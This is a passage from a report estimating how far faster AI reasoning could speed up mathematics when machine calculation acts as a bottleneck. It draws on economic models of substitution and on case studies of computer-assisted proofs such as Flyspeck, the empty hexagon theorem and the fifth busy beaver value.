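*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is more pessimistic about what happens when only some tasks speed up. It models an economy in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so the slow tasks, or "weak links", keep total output finite even if the output of every other task is infinite. It estimates that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared.

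*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) gives an example close to mathematics. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Benjamin Jones makes the same observation about economics, his own field. His computer inverts in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

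Suppose calculation had a weight of 10% in the 1970s and then grew by a factor of 100 million while thinking stayed the same. According to the formula, output would have risen by a factor of 1.1 at an elasticity of 0.5, by 6.3 at an elasticity of 1, and by about a million at an elasticity of 2. Mathematics has not sped up a millionfold, so calculation did not replace thinking as easily as an elasticity of 2 implies. Distinguishing an elasticity of 0.5 from one of 1 is much harder, because other things also changed the output of mathematics.

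A good idea can make a computation unnecessary, but a faster computer can't choose the question. The formula treats thinking and calculation symmetrically, though there is no reason to expect that symmetry in mathematics. The difference between the two inputs is also why Charles Jones and Tonetti's forecasts don't carry over here. In their model, machines improve quickly and the weak links are tasks that people do. If AI mathematicians did all the thinking, the weak link in mathematics would be calculation, which has a long record of rapid improvement.

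In a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor found that the members of a team were complementary inputs in every field, with a typical ρ of about −1, the value in Amdahl's law. A ρ this low means that a strong co-author can't fully make up for a weak one, but it is only weak evidence on whether a strong mathematician can do without a large computation. Jones names pure mathematics and software design as fields where superintelligence could multiply progress enormously, because cognition is nearly all of the work.

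### Which arguments fit mathematics

None of these estimates comes from mathematics, so each argument has to be judged separately. Davidson gave his reasons in roughly ascending order of importance, and the last fits mathematics well. He points out that the formula describes a process that fails if any one input is missing, whereas AI research has several routes to the same goal and needs only one of them to work. A theorem likewise needs only one proof. If four approaches to a conjecture require heavy calculation and a fifth does not, anyone clever enough to find the fifth can avoid the heavy calculation. Mathematicians as a group have even more freedom, since they can turn to problems that need less machine time.

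Davidson's point that a better algorithm lets an AI laboratory run more experiments on the same chips also applies to mathematics. An AI mathematician can rewrite a SAT solver, choose a better way of splitting a problem into cases or prove a lemma that halves the search. The calculation is still needed, but each hour of it achieves more. Helfgott's ladder of primes is an example with an unusually large gain.

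Smaller experiments are a weaker substitute for large ones in mathematics than in AI research. An AI researcher who tests an idea on a small model may learn enough about a large one to act on the result. Testing the first billion cases of a conjecture may likewise be enough for a mathematician to decide what to try to prove. But if the proof needs every case up to 10²⁷, checking only some of them does not complete it. Thinking can therefore replace calculation quite easily in exploration, but replacing it in a proof requires an argument that settles every unchecked case.

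A general proof removes the need to check individual cases. AI researchers have no equivalent, because somebody will want to run a training method before relying on it, however good the theory behind it. The elasticity therefore probably varies more in mathematics than in AI research, from close to zero in projects where nobody can find a general proof to very high in projects where somebody does.

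Mathematics has no exact counterpart to the dispute about frontier experiments, because no rule makes each year's theorems need larger computations than the last. Some families of problems do need more computation with each case. A search over n yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ combinations, so each further choice doubles the number, and even a solver that avoids most of them may need an amount of computation that grows exponentially. If mathematicians measured progress by solving the next case in such a family, they would be in the situation that Whitfill and Wu's second model describes, where the computation needed for each step grows faster than the machines improve. But they can also stop computing cases and look for a theorem about the whole family.

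### Dividing the chips

So far, this report has treated the amount of calculation as fixed while the amount of thinking grows. But when AI models do the thinking, both thinking and calculation run on chips, and a laboratory can move chips from one to the other.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips, all equally good at thinking and calculation, and works on many problems at once. A typical theorem takes 90 chip-hours of thinking and 10 of calculation. With 90 chips thinking and 10 calculating, the laboratory proves one theorem an hour. A better model then cuts the thinking to 0.9 chip-hours per theorem. If the laboratory leaves its chips where they are, it still proves one theorem an hour, because the ten calculating chips are no faster than before. If it moves all but about eight chips to calculation, it can prove 9.2 theorems an hour.

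Amdahl's law gives the same figure for a 10% share and a hundredfold gain, although here the total number of chips is fixed, and thinking replaces no calculation. If thinking can replace some calculation, the best division of the chips changes. The next table is for the same laboratory and hundredfold gain.

| Elasticity | Best share of chips for calculation | Theorems per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 9.2 |
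| 0.5 | 53% | 28 |
| 1 | 10% | 63 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 90 |

Moving chips from thinking to calculation also raises the caps. With unlimited efficiency in thinking, the laboratory can give almost all its chips to calculation. That is ten times as many as calculation had at the start, so the cap for each elasticity below 1 is ten times higher than with fixed calculation. Benjamin Jones derives the same result for research budgets. At an elasticity of 1/2, a bottleneck that takes a share s of spending limits the speed-up to 1/s² rather than 1/s, or 100 rather than 10 for a 10% share, because the money saved elsewhere goes to the bottleneck.

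The elasticity also determines how a laboratory should divide its chips between thinking and calculation. If it is below 1, better models make calculation the scarcer input, so calculation should get a larger share of the chips; if it is above 1, thinking should. Records of how laboratories change this division as their models improve would therefore be evidence about the elasticity, and probably better evidence than anything drawn from manufacturing.

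Few such records are public. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that governments ask companies for data including how they divide spending between experiments and running AI researchers. Economists have only begun to model this division. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates compute for experiments from compute for running models and lets either one limit progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the allocation of compute among all its uses to future research.

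The example simplifies in two ways. First, chips differ in what they do well. The Pythagorean proof ran on ordinary processors, whereas language models mostly run on GPUs. Second, a laboratory that wants one particular theorem gains less from dividing its chips well than a laboratory with many problems, because it can put every chip on thinking and then every chip on calculation. Both stages still include steps that must run one after another, however many chips the laboratory has.

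### More chips every year

If the elasticity is below 1 and thinking is practically unlimited, output is proportional to the amount of calculation, K, so doubling the number of machines doubles the cap. The caps in the first table are therefore multiples of today's output with today's hardware.

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI (October 2026) estimated from data through mid-2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If sales continue to grow at 2.5-fold a year, the total stock of chips will eventually grow at about the same rate. If mathematics also keeps a constant share of that stock, a cap of 10 will rise to about 100 after two and a half years and nearly 1,000 after five.

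Over a few years, hardware growth on that scale would matter as much as a fairly large error in the computational share. The cap would still matter, because a field at its cap speeds up only as fast as its hardware, even if its AI mathematicians improve much faster. The supply of thinking may already be growing faster than the supply of machines for calculation, which would make calculation relatively scarcer. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, though it expected that pace to slow.

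More chips also help some calculations much more than others. When the computation needed for a check is proportional to the number of cases, 2.5 times as many machines can check 2.5 times as many cases. When a search doubles in size with each added yes-or-no choice, the same increase in machines allows about 1.3 more choices. Extra machines barely help a Mersenne prime test.

### Calculation that no idea can remove

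An elasticity of 1 or more implies that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of calculation. The physicist Stephen Wolfram holds that this is false in general. He argues that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn what they do is to carry out every step. He concludes in *Can AI Solve Science?* (Wolfram) that AI will never completely solve science, because an AI system also has to compute and can't systematically get ahead of the process it is trying to predict.

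Wolfram accepts that every irreducible process contains what he calls pockets of reducibility, aspects that take little effort to work out, and that science has mostly concentrated on these. He considers whether the mathematics people choose to study lies entirely within such pockets. He answers that mathematics is hard because people keep running into irreducibility. But mathematics could also be hard because shortcuts exist and are difficult to find, in which case better thinkers would remove much of the difficulty.

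One of his experiments illustrates the difference between these explanations. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed rule. The network predicted the simple regions of the pattern correctly but got the complicated ones only roughly right. This shows that a small network did not find a shortcut by matching patterns, but one may still exist, and an AI mathematician would look for it by proving theorems about the rule.

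Wolfram has since looked for firmer evidence by exhaustive search. In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (Wolfram), he lists all the Turing machines of a given small size and compares how fast they compute the same function. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a short table of rules, and its number of states is a measure of the size of that table. Because the search covers every machine of a given size, the fastest one it finds is the fastest of that size. Wolfram found many functions that only one machine of a given size can compute, so no faster program of that size exists.

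Larger machines can sometimes compute the same function much faster. Only one three-state machine computes a certain function, and the number of steps it takes roughly quadruples with each extra digit of input. Among the 4.3 billion four-state machines, 2,220 compute that function, and one of them needs at most seven steps once the input is long enough. Another slow three-state function is computed by 1,602 four-state machines, but none is substantially faster.

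Anyone who had studied only the three-state machines would have called both functions irreducible and been wrong about the first by an exponential factor. Wolfram expects that as machines grow, more and more functions will have no significant shortcut at any size, but he does not present this as a theorem. He also says there is usually no rigorous way to establish irreducibility in a particular case. Wolfram Science, the online edition of his book *A New Kind of Science*, reports that decades of work on the difficulty of computations had produced almost no firm lower bounds, and that new algorithms had several times made calculations far more efficient than anyone had thought possible.

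Some calculation is nevertheless provably unavoidable. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. Roughly, the theorem is that a sufficiently larger time limit always lets computers solve more problems. For example, some yes-or-no problems can be solved in about n³ steps on an input of length n, but not in about n².

The proof constructs such a problem. The input is the text of a program. The task is to run that program on its own text for up to about n³ steps and, if it answers yes or no in that time, to give the opposite answer. Suppose a program solved this task in about n² steps. Given its own text, padded with blanks if necessary to make n large, it would finish well within the limit. The correct answer would then be the opposite of its own, so it would be wrong. Even a very intelligent AI therefore could not find such a program, because none can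 exist.

The theorem shows that ideas cannot always replace calculation. It has much less bearing on mathematics as people practise it, because it concerns methods that must work for every input of a problem. A conjecture is a single question with a single answer, which a program can print in one step. The difficulty is in finding and checking a proof, so the length of the shortest proof is what matters. The Pythagorean result has no known ordinary proof, but that doesn't mean every proof of it is enormous.

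The problem in the proof is also artificial, since it refers to programs that run on their own text. But its difficulty carries over to some natural problems. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that any method for deciding every statement about the addition of whole numbers must take a doubly exponential number of steps on some of them, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a statement of length n. This bound applies only to the hardest statements of each length, so a method can be impractically slow on those and still quickly decide every statement a mathematician would want to ask about.

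If some of the calculation in mathematics is unavoidable, the elasticity is high while shortcuts remain to be found and falls to zero once they run out. Amdahl's law then applies to the calculation that is left. Suppose calculation takes 10% of a project's time and good ideas can remove at most nine-tenths of that calculation. The remainder takes 1% of the original time, so even unlimited thinking makes the project at most 100 times faster unless the machines also improve.

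## Records of computer-assisted proofs: how much of the work was calculation

The 10% and 1% shares in the earlier examples were invented. Papers on large computer-assisted proofs usually report how long the machines ran, and some contain enough dates to estimate how long the whole project took. The table covers six of the best-known projects, with separate rows for the original proof of the Kepler conjecture and its later formal version, Flyspeck.

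| Project | Length of project | CPU-hours | Elapsed machine time | Share of elapsed time | Share if thinking were 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projective plane of order 10 (1989) | about 16 years | not found | not found | unknown | unknown |
| Kepler conjecture (1998) | over 4 years | not found | not found | unknown | unknown |
| Flyspeck (2014) | 11.5 years | 5,000 | under 7 days | 0.2% | 14% |
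| Pythagorean triples (2016) | not found | 35,000, plus 16,000 for checking | 2 days | 1.1%* | 53%* |
| Schur number five (2017) | not found | 123,000, plus 316,000 for checking | under 3 days | 1.6%* | 63%* |
| Empty hexagon (2024) | 8 months | 17,300, including checking | about 17 hours | 0.3% | 23% |
| Fifth busy beaver value (2024) | 2 years | 13 | 13 hours | 0.07% | 7% |

Shares with an asterisk are based on an assumed project length of six months. The last column is calculated with machine time unchanged and everything else 100 times faster.

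In the five rows with a known running time, the main calculation took at most a week. Calculation's true share of the work is somewhat higher, because these figures mostly leave out the tests that came before the final run.

### Where the years went

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that in 1994 he began experimenting with the kind of partition of space his proof relied on. He and Sam Ferguson announced the proof in August 1998. A panel of twelve referees checked it for years before quitting from exhaustion. Full publication came nearly eight years after submission, so checking the proof by hand took longer than finding it.

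Frustrated by the delay, Hales launched Flyspeck, which took an estimated 20 work-years. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the heaviest calculation, which verified more than 23,000 inequalities by interval arithmetic, took about 5,000 processor-hours, almost all of them on 32 cores. A second run, at Radboud University, took six days.

The busy beaver project was even more one-sided. The fifth busy beaver value is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with five states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before stopping. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is 47,176,870. The proof, written in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, establishes whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. It first ran in about 13 hours on a laptop, and later in 45 minutes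 on 13 cores.

Hundreds of people took part in the project, which started online in 2022 and had its proof by spring 2024. They spent most of their effort inventing deciders, programs that can prove that no machine in a whole family ever stops. No decider worked for thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs, one of them almost 7,000 lines long. The 13 hours don't include the runs contributors made while developing deciders, or earlier attempts such as a 2003 program that left 43 machines undecided.

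Schur number five is the largest n for which the numbers 1 to n can be coloured with five colours so that whenever a + b = c, the three numbers are not all the same colour. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) showed that it is 160. Splitting the problem into cases took 27,600 CPU-hours, and solving them took another 95,600. With 2,400 copies of the solver running at once, both steps were finished in under three days. Producing the proof in a checkable format and verifying it took 36 CPU-years, about two and a half times the CPU time needed to find it. On the same processors, this would have added five or six days.

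The biggest gap in the table is the search for a projective plane of order 10. Such a plane would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line and any two lines meeting in exactly one point. Mathematicians showed in the 1970s that a code derived from such a plane would have to contain at least one of three patterns. Computer searches published in 1973, 1986 and 1989 excluded one pattern each (Bright, Cheung and colleagues, 2020, *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*).

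For the last and hardest pattern, Clement Lam and his colleagues started from 66 possible corners of the table that lists which points lie on which lines. They ruled out 21 by argument, extended the other 45 in 639,624 ways and found that none could be completed. *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020) refers to "an enormous amount of computing" in the 1970s and 1980s. On the machines of that time, calculation may well have taken a larger share of this project than of any other in this report's table.

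### The empty hexagon from encoding to checking

*Happy Ending* (Heule and Scheucher, 2024) proved that every set of 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, contains an empty hexagon, which is a convex hexagon with corners in the set and none of the other points inside. A set of 29 points without one had been known since 2002. Heule and Scheucher first met at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in June 2023 and released the paper the following March, so the project took about eight months, although Scheucher had worked on similar problems before.

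A SAT solver can't work with coordinates, so Heule and Scheucher replaced them with yes-or-no facts. They numbered the points from left to right. For every three points a, b and c in that order, a variable records whether c lies above the line through a and b. Thirty points give 4,060 such variables, which determine whether a given point lies inside a given triangle.

Six points form an empty hexagon exactly when all 20 triangles with corners among them are empty. So for each of the 593,775 ways to choose six of the 30 points, the formula requires at least one of the 20 triangles to contain a point. If no setting of the variables meets all these requirements, every set of 30 points contains an empty hexagon.

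Early tests suggested that standard tools would need about 1,000 CPU-years to show this. Heule and Scheucher then noticed that the solver was discarding some of the triangle conditions as redundant, and they worked out why. Take a convex hexagon with corners a, b, c, d, e and f, in order, and suppose that triangle ace is empty. If triangle abc contains any points, replace b with the one closest to line ac. This gives a smaller hexagon in which the new triangle abc is empty. Doing the same at d and f produces an empty hexagon, so only triangle ace needs to be tested, instead of all 20 triangles.

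This idea and extra variables that shorten the formula cut the solving time on a randomly chosen sub-problem from 243 seconds to 39. Another condition removed most mirror images, which roughly halved the number of cases.

The next step was to split the problem into independent cases that could run on many machines. Heule and Scheucher tested ways to do this on an easier theorem about 24 points. With an existing splitting tool, the calculation would have needed about 10,000 CPU-hours, ten times as many as without splitting. They also split the problem by hand, according to how neighbouring points near the middle of the row are arranged. The best number of cases was 7,393, which took 231 CPU-hours, compared with 521 for 57 cases and 607 for 312,418.

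The formula became about 6 times faster to solve, the mirror images gave a factor of 2, and better splitting gave a factor of about 43. Together, these gains multiply to roughly 500, which matches the drop in computing time for the main theorem from an estimated 1,000 CPU-years to about 2. The match is partly luck, since the gains come from different test problems.

Heule and Scheucher split the proof of their main theorem into 312,418 cases and ran them on 1,000 rented machines. A case took just under 200 seconds on average, and the hardest took less than an hour. If each machine ran one case at a time, the whole run would have taken about 17 hours.

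Checking added almost nothing to this. Each solver sent its deductions to a formally verified checker on another core, which kept up easily. Nobody had to store the full proof, which would have filled 180 terabytes. A separate 12-second calculation confirmed that the cases covered every possibility.

The argument that turns the geometry into a formula still rested on human reasoning. For *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number*, Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) spent about 300 hours over three months proving this argument in Lean. They corrected a small error in the step that orders the points, then solved the formula again on another cluster in 25,877 CPU-hours.

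### Hours, days and money

The Lean verification is especially useful because we have a figure for the human working time. The next table compares that time with the machine time in several ways, assuming that the calculation ran on 1,000 cores and that an hour of a researcher's time costs $50. The lower machine price is a little under one cent per core-hour, which is what Andrew Sutherland paid for his 300 core-years. The higher price is an assumed five cents.

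| Measure | People | Machines | Share of calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked, adding up all processors | 300 | 25,877 | 99% |
| Elapsed time | 3 months in all | 26 hours | 1.2% |
| Cost at the lower machine price | $15,000 | $200 | 1.3% |
| Cost at the higher machine price | $15,000 | $1,300 | 8% |

Calculation is nearly all of the work by the first measure and a small part of it by the others. The first measure isn't very meaningful, though, because it adds human hours to processor-hours, and a processor-hour is thousands of times cheaper than a human hour.

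A calculation has to be much larger to make up a big share of the cost. "Schur Number Five" took about 50 CPU-years, including the check, which would cost about $3,300 at the lower price and $22,000 at the higher one. If the thinking took 1,000 hours and cost $50,000, calculation would be 6% to 31% of the total.

Elapsed time has a different problem, which is that it includes nights, weekends and other work. Subercaseaux and colleagues spent 300 hours over three months, only a seventh of the elapsed time. An AI mathematician that worked at human speed but never stopped would need 12.5 days for the same thinking. The 26 hours of calculation would then be 8% of the project instead of 1.2%, even without faster thinking.

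### Thinking 100 times faster

If thinking had been 100 times faster, the busy beaver project would have gone 93 times faster, Flyspeck 86 times and the empty hexagon 77 times. The two projects whose length was assumed would have gained less, with speed-ups of 48 times for the Pythagorean triples and 38 times for Schur number five. If checking the Schur proof had added five or six days, that project's speed-up would fall to about 18 times.

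Calculation's share of the time after the speed-up depends heavily on how long we assume Heule spent on Schur number five. It would be 29% if he spent two years and 84% if he spent two months.

These estimates also count all the time people spent away from the problem as thinking that AI could speed up. If we count only working hours, the Lean verification would need 3 hours of thinking and 26 of calculation. Calculation would then take about 90% of the project's time, and speeding up the thinking further could save at most 3 hours.

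More machines would allow a much larger speed-up. The hardest case in the empty hexagon proof took under an hour, so with one core for each case, the whole calculation could have finished in about an hour. If thinking were also instantaneous, the eight-month project would take about an hour, a speed-up of nearly 6,000 times. With the original 1,000 machines, the speed-up could be at most 340 times.

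Test runs would become a bigger nuisance for a faster mathematician. The experiments with different numbers of cases for the 24-point theorem used about 2,900 CPU-hours, 17% as much as the main calculation. In the best of them, the hardest case took 16 minutes. Researchers can do something else for 16 minutes, but an AI mathematician that thinks 100 times faster could do more than a day's worth of human thinking in that time. If it has to see each result before choosing the next experiment, a long series of short tests could delay it more than the final run. Published papers rarely report how many such tests there were.

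Calculation would also make up a larger share of the cost if thinking became 100 times cheaper as well as faster. The thinking in the Lean verification would then cost $150, and calculation would be 57% of the total at the lower machine price and 90% at the higher one. The whole project would still cost far less than before.

### Figures for the whole field

These records don't show what share of time calculation takes in mathematics as a whole. Counts of papers that cite mathematical software, such as those in the swMATH database, can measure how common software use is, but not how long anyone waited for it. A cited computer algebra system may have run for a second or a year, and some authors run programs without citing them. Surveys that ask mathematicians whether they use computers don't measure waiting time either. A useful survey would ask how many days of each project people spent waiting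 for a result with nothing else to do on the project.

The six projects give only a rough idea of how much mathematical work is calculation, because they are famous for their calculations and most mathematical papers involve far less. If one project in ten spent 1.6% of its time on calculation, as the table assumes for Schur number five, and the rest spent none, the average would be 0.16%. Duraisamy guesses that insight and routine mathematical labour make up 90% of the work, which leaves 10% for everything else. Calculation is probably only a small part of that 10%, unless test runs took several times as long as the final ones.

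### Calculations missing from the record

Published proofs contain only calculations that were feasible, and researchers often have to work hard to make them so. Heule and colleagues first estimated that the Pythagorean problem would take 300,000 CPU-hours. They reduced this to 35,000 by hand-tuning the constants that guide the splitting. Early tests suggested that Schur number five would take many decades of CPU time, but it eventually took 14 CPU-years.

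In each of these cases, as with the empty hexagon, the final run took no more than a few days on the machines available, partly because the researchers kept looking for ways to shorten it until it did. The share of the work done by calculation therefore depends on the researchers' budget and patience as well as on the problem.

Flyspeck, by contrast, used more calculation to shorten the written proof. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a new way of partitioning space that made the written part of the Kepler proof much shorter but required more cases and longer calculations. Hales adopted it for the formal proof. One of the searches grew from 20 million graphs to two billion. Hales and colleagues write that the original proof used computers as a last resort, whereas the new one used them to replace many laborious lemmas.

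Using machine time to avoid proving lemmas made sense when each lemma took weeks of human effort. A team of AI mathematicians might prefer to prove the lemmas and use less machine time. The 14% in the table for Flyspeck could therefore be too high, because it is based on the assumption that a team with much faster thinkers would have chosen the same calculation.

Other projects are missing from these records because no one has found a way to make them feasible. Heule thought that Schur number six might be beyond any computational method. Its value is at least 536, so a proof would have to rule out every colouring of at least 537 numbers with six colours. There are more than 10⁴¹⁷ of these, compared with about 10¹¹² for Schur number five, which he solved and which involved 161 numbers and five colours. Solvers can rule out almost all colourings without checking each one, but nobody knows how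 to do this for enough of them. With present methods, practically all of the work would be calculation, and faster thinking would help only by finding a better method.

Heule considered a variant, the fifth weak Schur number, more realistic. In this version a and b must be different, and mathematicians had conjectured since the 1950s that the answer was 196. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) cites a draft by Fred Rowley titled "Weak Schur number five exceeds two hundred". If Rowley's colouring is correct, a team that had set out to prove the conjecture would have been trying to prove something false.

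Some missing results are held up by difficult mathematics rather than a shortage of computers. Finding the sixth busy beaver value involves about 33 billion Turing machines, roughly 180 times as many as the fifth. The collaboration has dealt with all but about 1,214 of them. One of the remaining machines, called Antihydra, runs forever if and only if a certain number sequence never contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. This statement resembles the Collatz conjecture, which is notoriously hard.

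If Antihydra runs forever, no amount of simulation can prove it, so solving the problem depends more on a new idea than on more computing power. Blanchard and colleagues predict that the sixth Busy Beaver value will never be proved, though they note that Allen Brady made the same prediction about the fifth in 1990.

Some problems may need only slightly more computation than is practical now. Seventeen points are enough to guarantee a convex hexagon if it doesn't have to be empty. Erdős and Szekeres conjectured that 33 points guarantee a convex heptagon, but nobody has proved this. Subercaseaux and colleagues found that a laptop solves the hexagon case in 28 seconds with the newer formula, compared with 787 seconds with an earlier one. They hope further gains of this kind will eventually settle the heptagon case.

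## Comparisons of new ideas with faster machines

A long calculation can become short because somebody finds a better method or because machines improve, and over twenty years both usually happen. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, separated the two effects by running both old and recent SAT solvers on each of two computers, a Pentium III from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems from past solver competitions. The table shows the average number of problems solved by three old solvers and by three recent ones.

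| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

Twenty years of new methods achieved slightly more than twenty years of new hardware, with 94 problems solved against 80. The lead disappears if each team may use whichever of its three solvers does best on a given problem, because new solvers on the old computer and old solvers on the new one then both solve 124. Solvers also differed greatly in how much they gained from the new computer. Grasp, from 1996, went from 73 problems to 76, and Siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93.

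New solvers and new machines did much better together than their separate gains would suggest. The 2019 computer added 27 problems for the old solvers and 97 for the new ones. A count of solved problems can exaggerate this effect, because many problems have similar difficulty and a small gain in speed can make many of them solvable at once. But if the difficulties followed a bell curve and the two gains were independent, the new solvers would have solved only about 124 problems on the new machine. One explanation is that developers tune their programs to the computers they own. Fichte and colleagues suspected this when MapleSat19, the strongest solver on the 2019 computer, did worst of the three recent solvers on the Pentium.

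The problem set probably favours the new solvers, since developers had long used it to tune their solvers. The old team was also limited to solvers that still ran, because the source code of some early ones was lost. On the other hand, every solver was restricted to one core and half a gigabyte of memory, which removed much of the modern computer's advantage.

### Optimisation software

Some proofs need linear programming, which finds the best solution to a set of linear constraints. The proof of the Kepler conjecture used it for tens of thousands of cases. When some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, the task is called mixed-integer programming. Thorsten Koch and three colleagues (2022) compared solvers from about 2001 with those of 2020. They estimated that hardware had become about 20 times faster at these tasks, and that better algorithms contributed a further factor of about 9 for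 linear programs and 50 for mixed-integer ones. The total speed-ups were therefore roughly 180 and 1,000, though results varied widely between problems. These figures understate the progress in algorithms, because no speed-up can be measured for the many problems that are routine today but that the old solvers could not solve in a reasonable time.

Studies whose data start earlier found faster progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that, with hardware held fixed, solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on 1,892 mixed-integer problems. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speed-up from software between 1991 and 2015, and one of about 570,000-fold from hardware over nearly the same period. The software speed-up works out to 76% a year, compared with about 22% a year for Koch and colleagues' factor of 50.

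Part of the difference comes from the 1990s, when programmers implemented older theoretical ideas. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a new version of a commercial solver that was almost ten times as fast as the previous one. Its programmers had added cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number ones. Ralph Gomory had published a way to find them in 1958. On a chart of solver speeds, the jump is labelled "Mining Theoretical Backlog". An AI system could work through a similar backlog by reading old papers, programming their methods and testing the results, without discovering anything new.

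Some of the gains credited to ideas may be partly due to faster machines. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* suggests that researchers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but can't explore most of them until computers improve. If so, testing old and new solvers on the same machine doesn't remove the influence of hardware, because the newer solver's developers had faster machines to work with.

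### Methods that never improved

SAT solvers have an active research community, and optimisation solvers have paying customers. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, studied a broader sample of 113 algorithm families, where each family solves one problem, such as sorting a list. They drew the families from 57 textbooks and traced their history in more than 1,137 research papers. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the input than that of earlier algorithms.

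About half of the algorithm families had barely improved, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because a method whose number of steps grows as a fixed power of the input size replaced one whose number of steps grows exponentially. How these gains compare with those from faster hardware depends on the size of the problem.

| Size of the input | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
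|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
| One million | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 43% | 28% |

A better method usually saves a larger fraction of the work on larger problems. For finding the nearest neighbour of a point in a data set, it reduces the work about 15-fold with 100 points and about four-million-fold with 100 million.

The half of the families that barely improved includes problems whose best known method is already optimal and problems for which a better method may exist but nobody has found one. Better thinkers can't help with the first kind but might make large improvements on the second, and Sherry and Thompson do not say how many families belong to each. They also found that 34% of the families then known improved during the 1970s, and that improvements became rarer afterwards. They suggest that some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, or that researchers had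 already found the easy improvements.

Measuring progress by worst-case running time misses most of the improvement seen in the time leap test. Every known method for SAT problems in general still takes exponentially many steps in the worst case, so by this standard the field has hardly progressed, although recent solvers finish many problems that older ones could not. Mathematicians usually need an answer for one particular formula, which often has structure that a program can exploit.

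### The ternary Goldbach conjecture

An idea can also reduce the calculation needed for a proof. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes, but he gave no figure for "sufficiently large". Later mathematicians found explicit thresholds, each leaving a finite set of smaller numbers for a computer to check. The last column of the table lists the square root of each threshold, which is roughly the number of steps needed for a ladder of primes like Helfgott's.

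| Proof | Covers odd numbers above | Steps left for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Borozdkin (1956) | a number with 4 million digits | a number with 2 million digits |
| Chen and Wang (1989) | 10⁴³⁰⁰⁰ | 10²¹⁵⁰⁰ |
| Liu and Wang (2002) | 2 × 10¹³⁴⁶ | 10⁶⁷³ |
| Helfgott (2013) | 10²⁷ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Deshouillers and colleagues (1997), assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ |

No computer could have completed the proof in 2002. Helfgott's estimate reduced the remaining work by a factor of about 10⁶⁶⁰. If computing power grew 2.5-fold every year, the rate that Epoch AI found for new AI chips, it would take about 1,650 years to grow by the same factor.

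Meanwhile, Yannick Saouter had checked the odd numbers up to 10²⁰ by 1998, and Helfgott and Platt later reached 8.875 × 10³⁰, almost 9,000 times as far as Helfgott's final estimate required. Helfgott could therefore have stopped improving the estimate once it fell below 8.875 × 10³⁰. Over this last range, more calculation could replace a better argument and vice versa, because checking up to a threshold 10,000 times higher takes only about 100 times as many steps. More machines could not have closed the gap between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁴⁶, which required a better argument.

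Helfgott's argument also relied on a calculation by Platt, who used interval arithmetic to verify that the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds up to a limited height for a large but finite set of the functions it concerns.

The 1997 proof shows how much calculation a single strong theorem can save. Jean-Marc Deshouillers, Gove Effinger, Herman te Riele and Dmitrii Zinoviev assumed the whole generalised Riemann hypothesis, which lowered the threshold to 10²⁰. The hypothesis also limits the gaps between primes, so they needed no ladder of primes. Every odd number in the remaining range has a suitable prime at most 1.615 × 10¹² below it, and a computer confirmed that every even number from 4 up to that distance is a sum of two primes. The check of even numbers behind Helfgott's proof went 2.5 million times as far.

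The limit on gaps follows from the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, which now has a proof. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld derived a bound from the hypothesis which implies that any large number up to 10²⁷ has a prime within about 10¹⁶ below it. The existing check of even numbers extends well beyond 10¹⁶, so Helfgott's ladder would no longer be necessary. Lowering his threshold to 10²⁰ in the same way would require the generalised hypothesis, which covers many more functions.

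### The four-colour theorem

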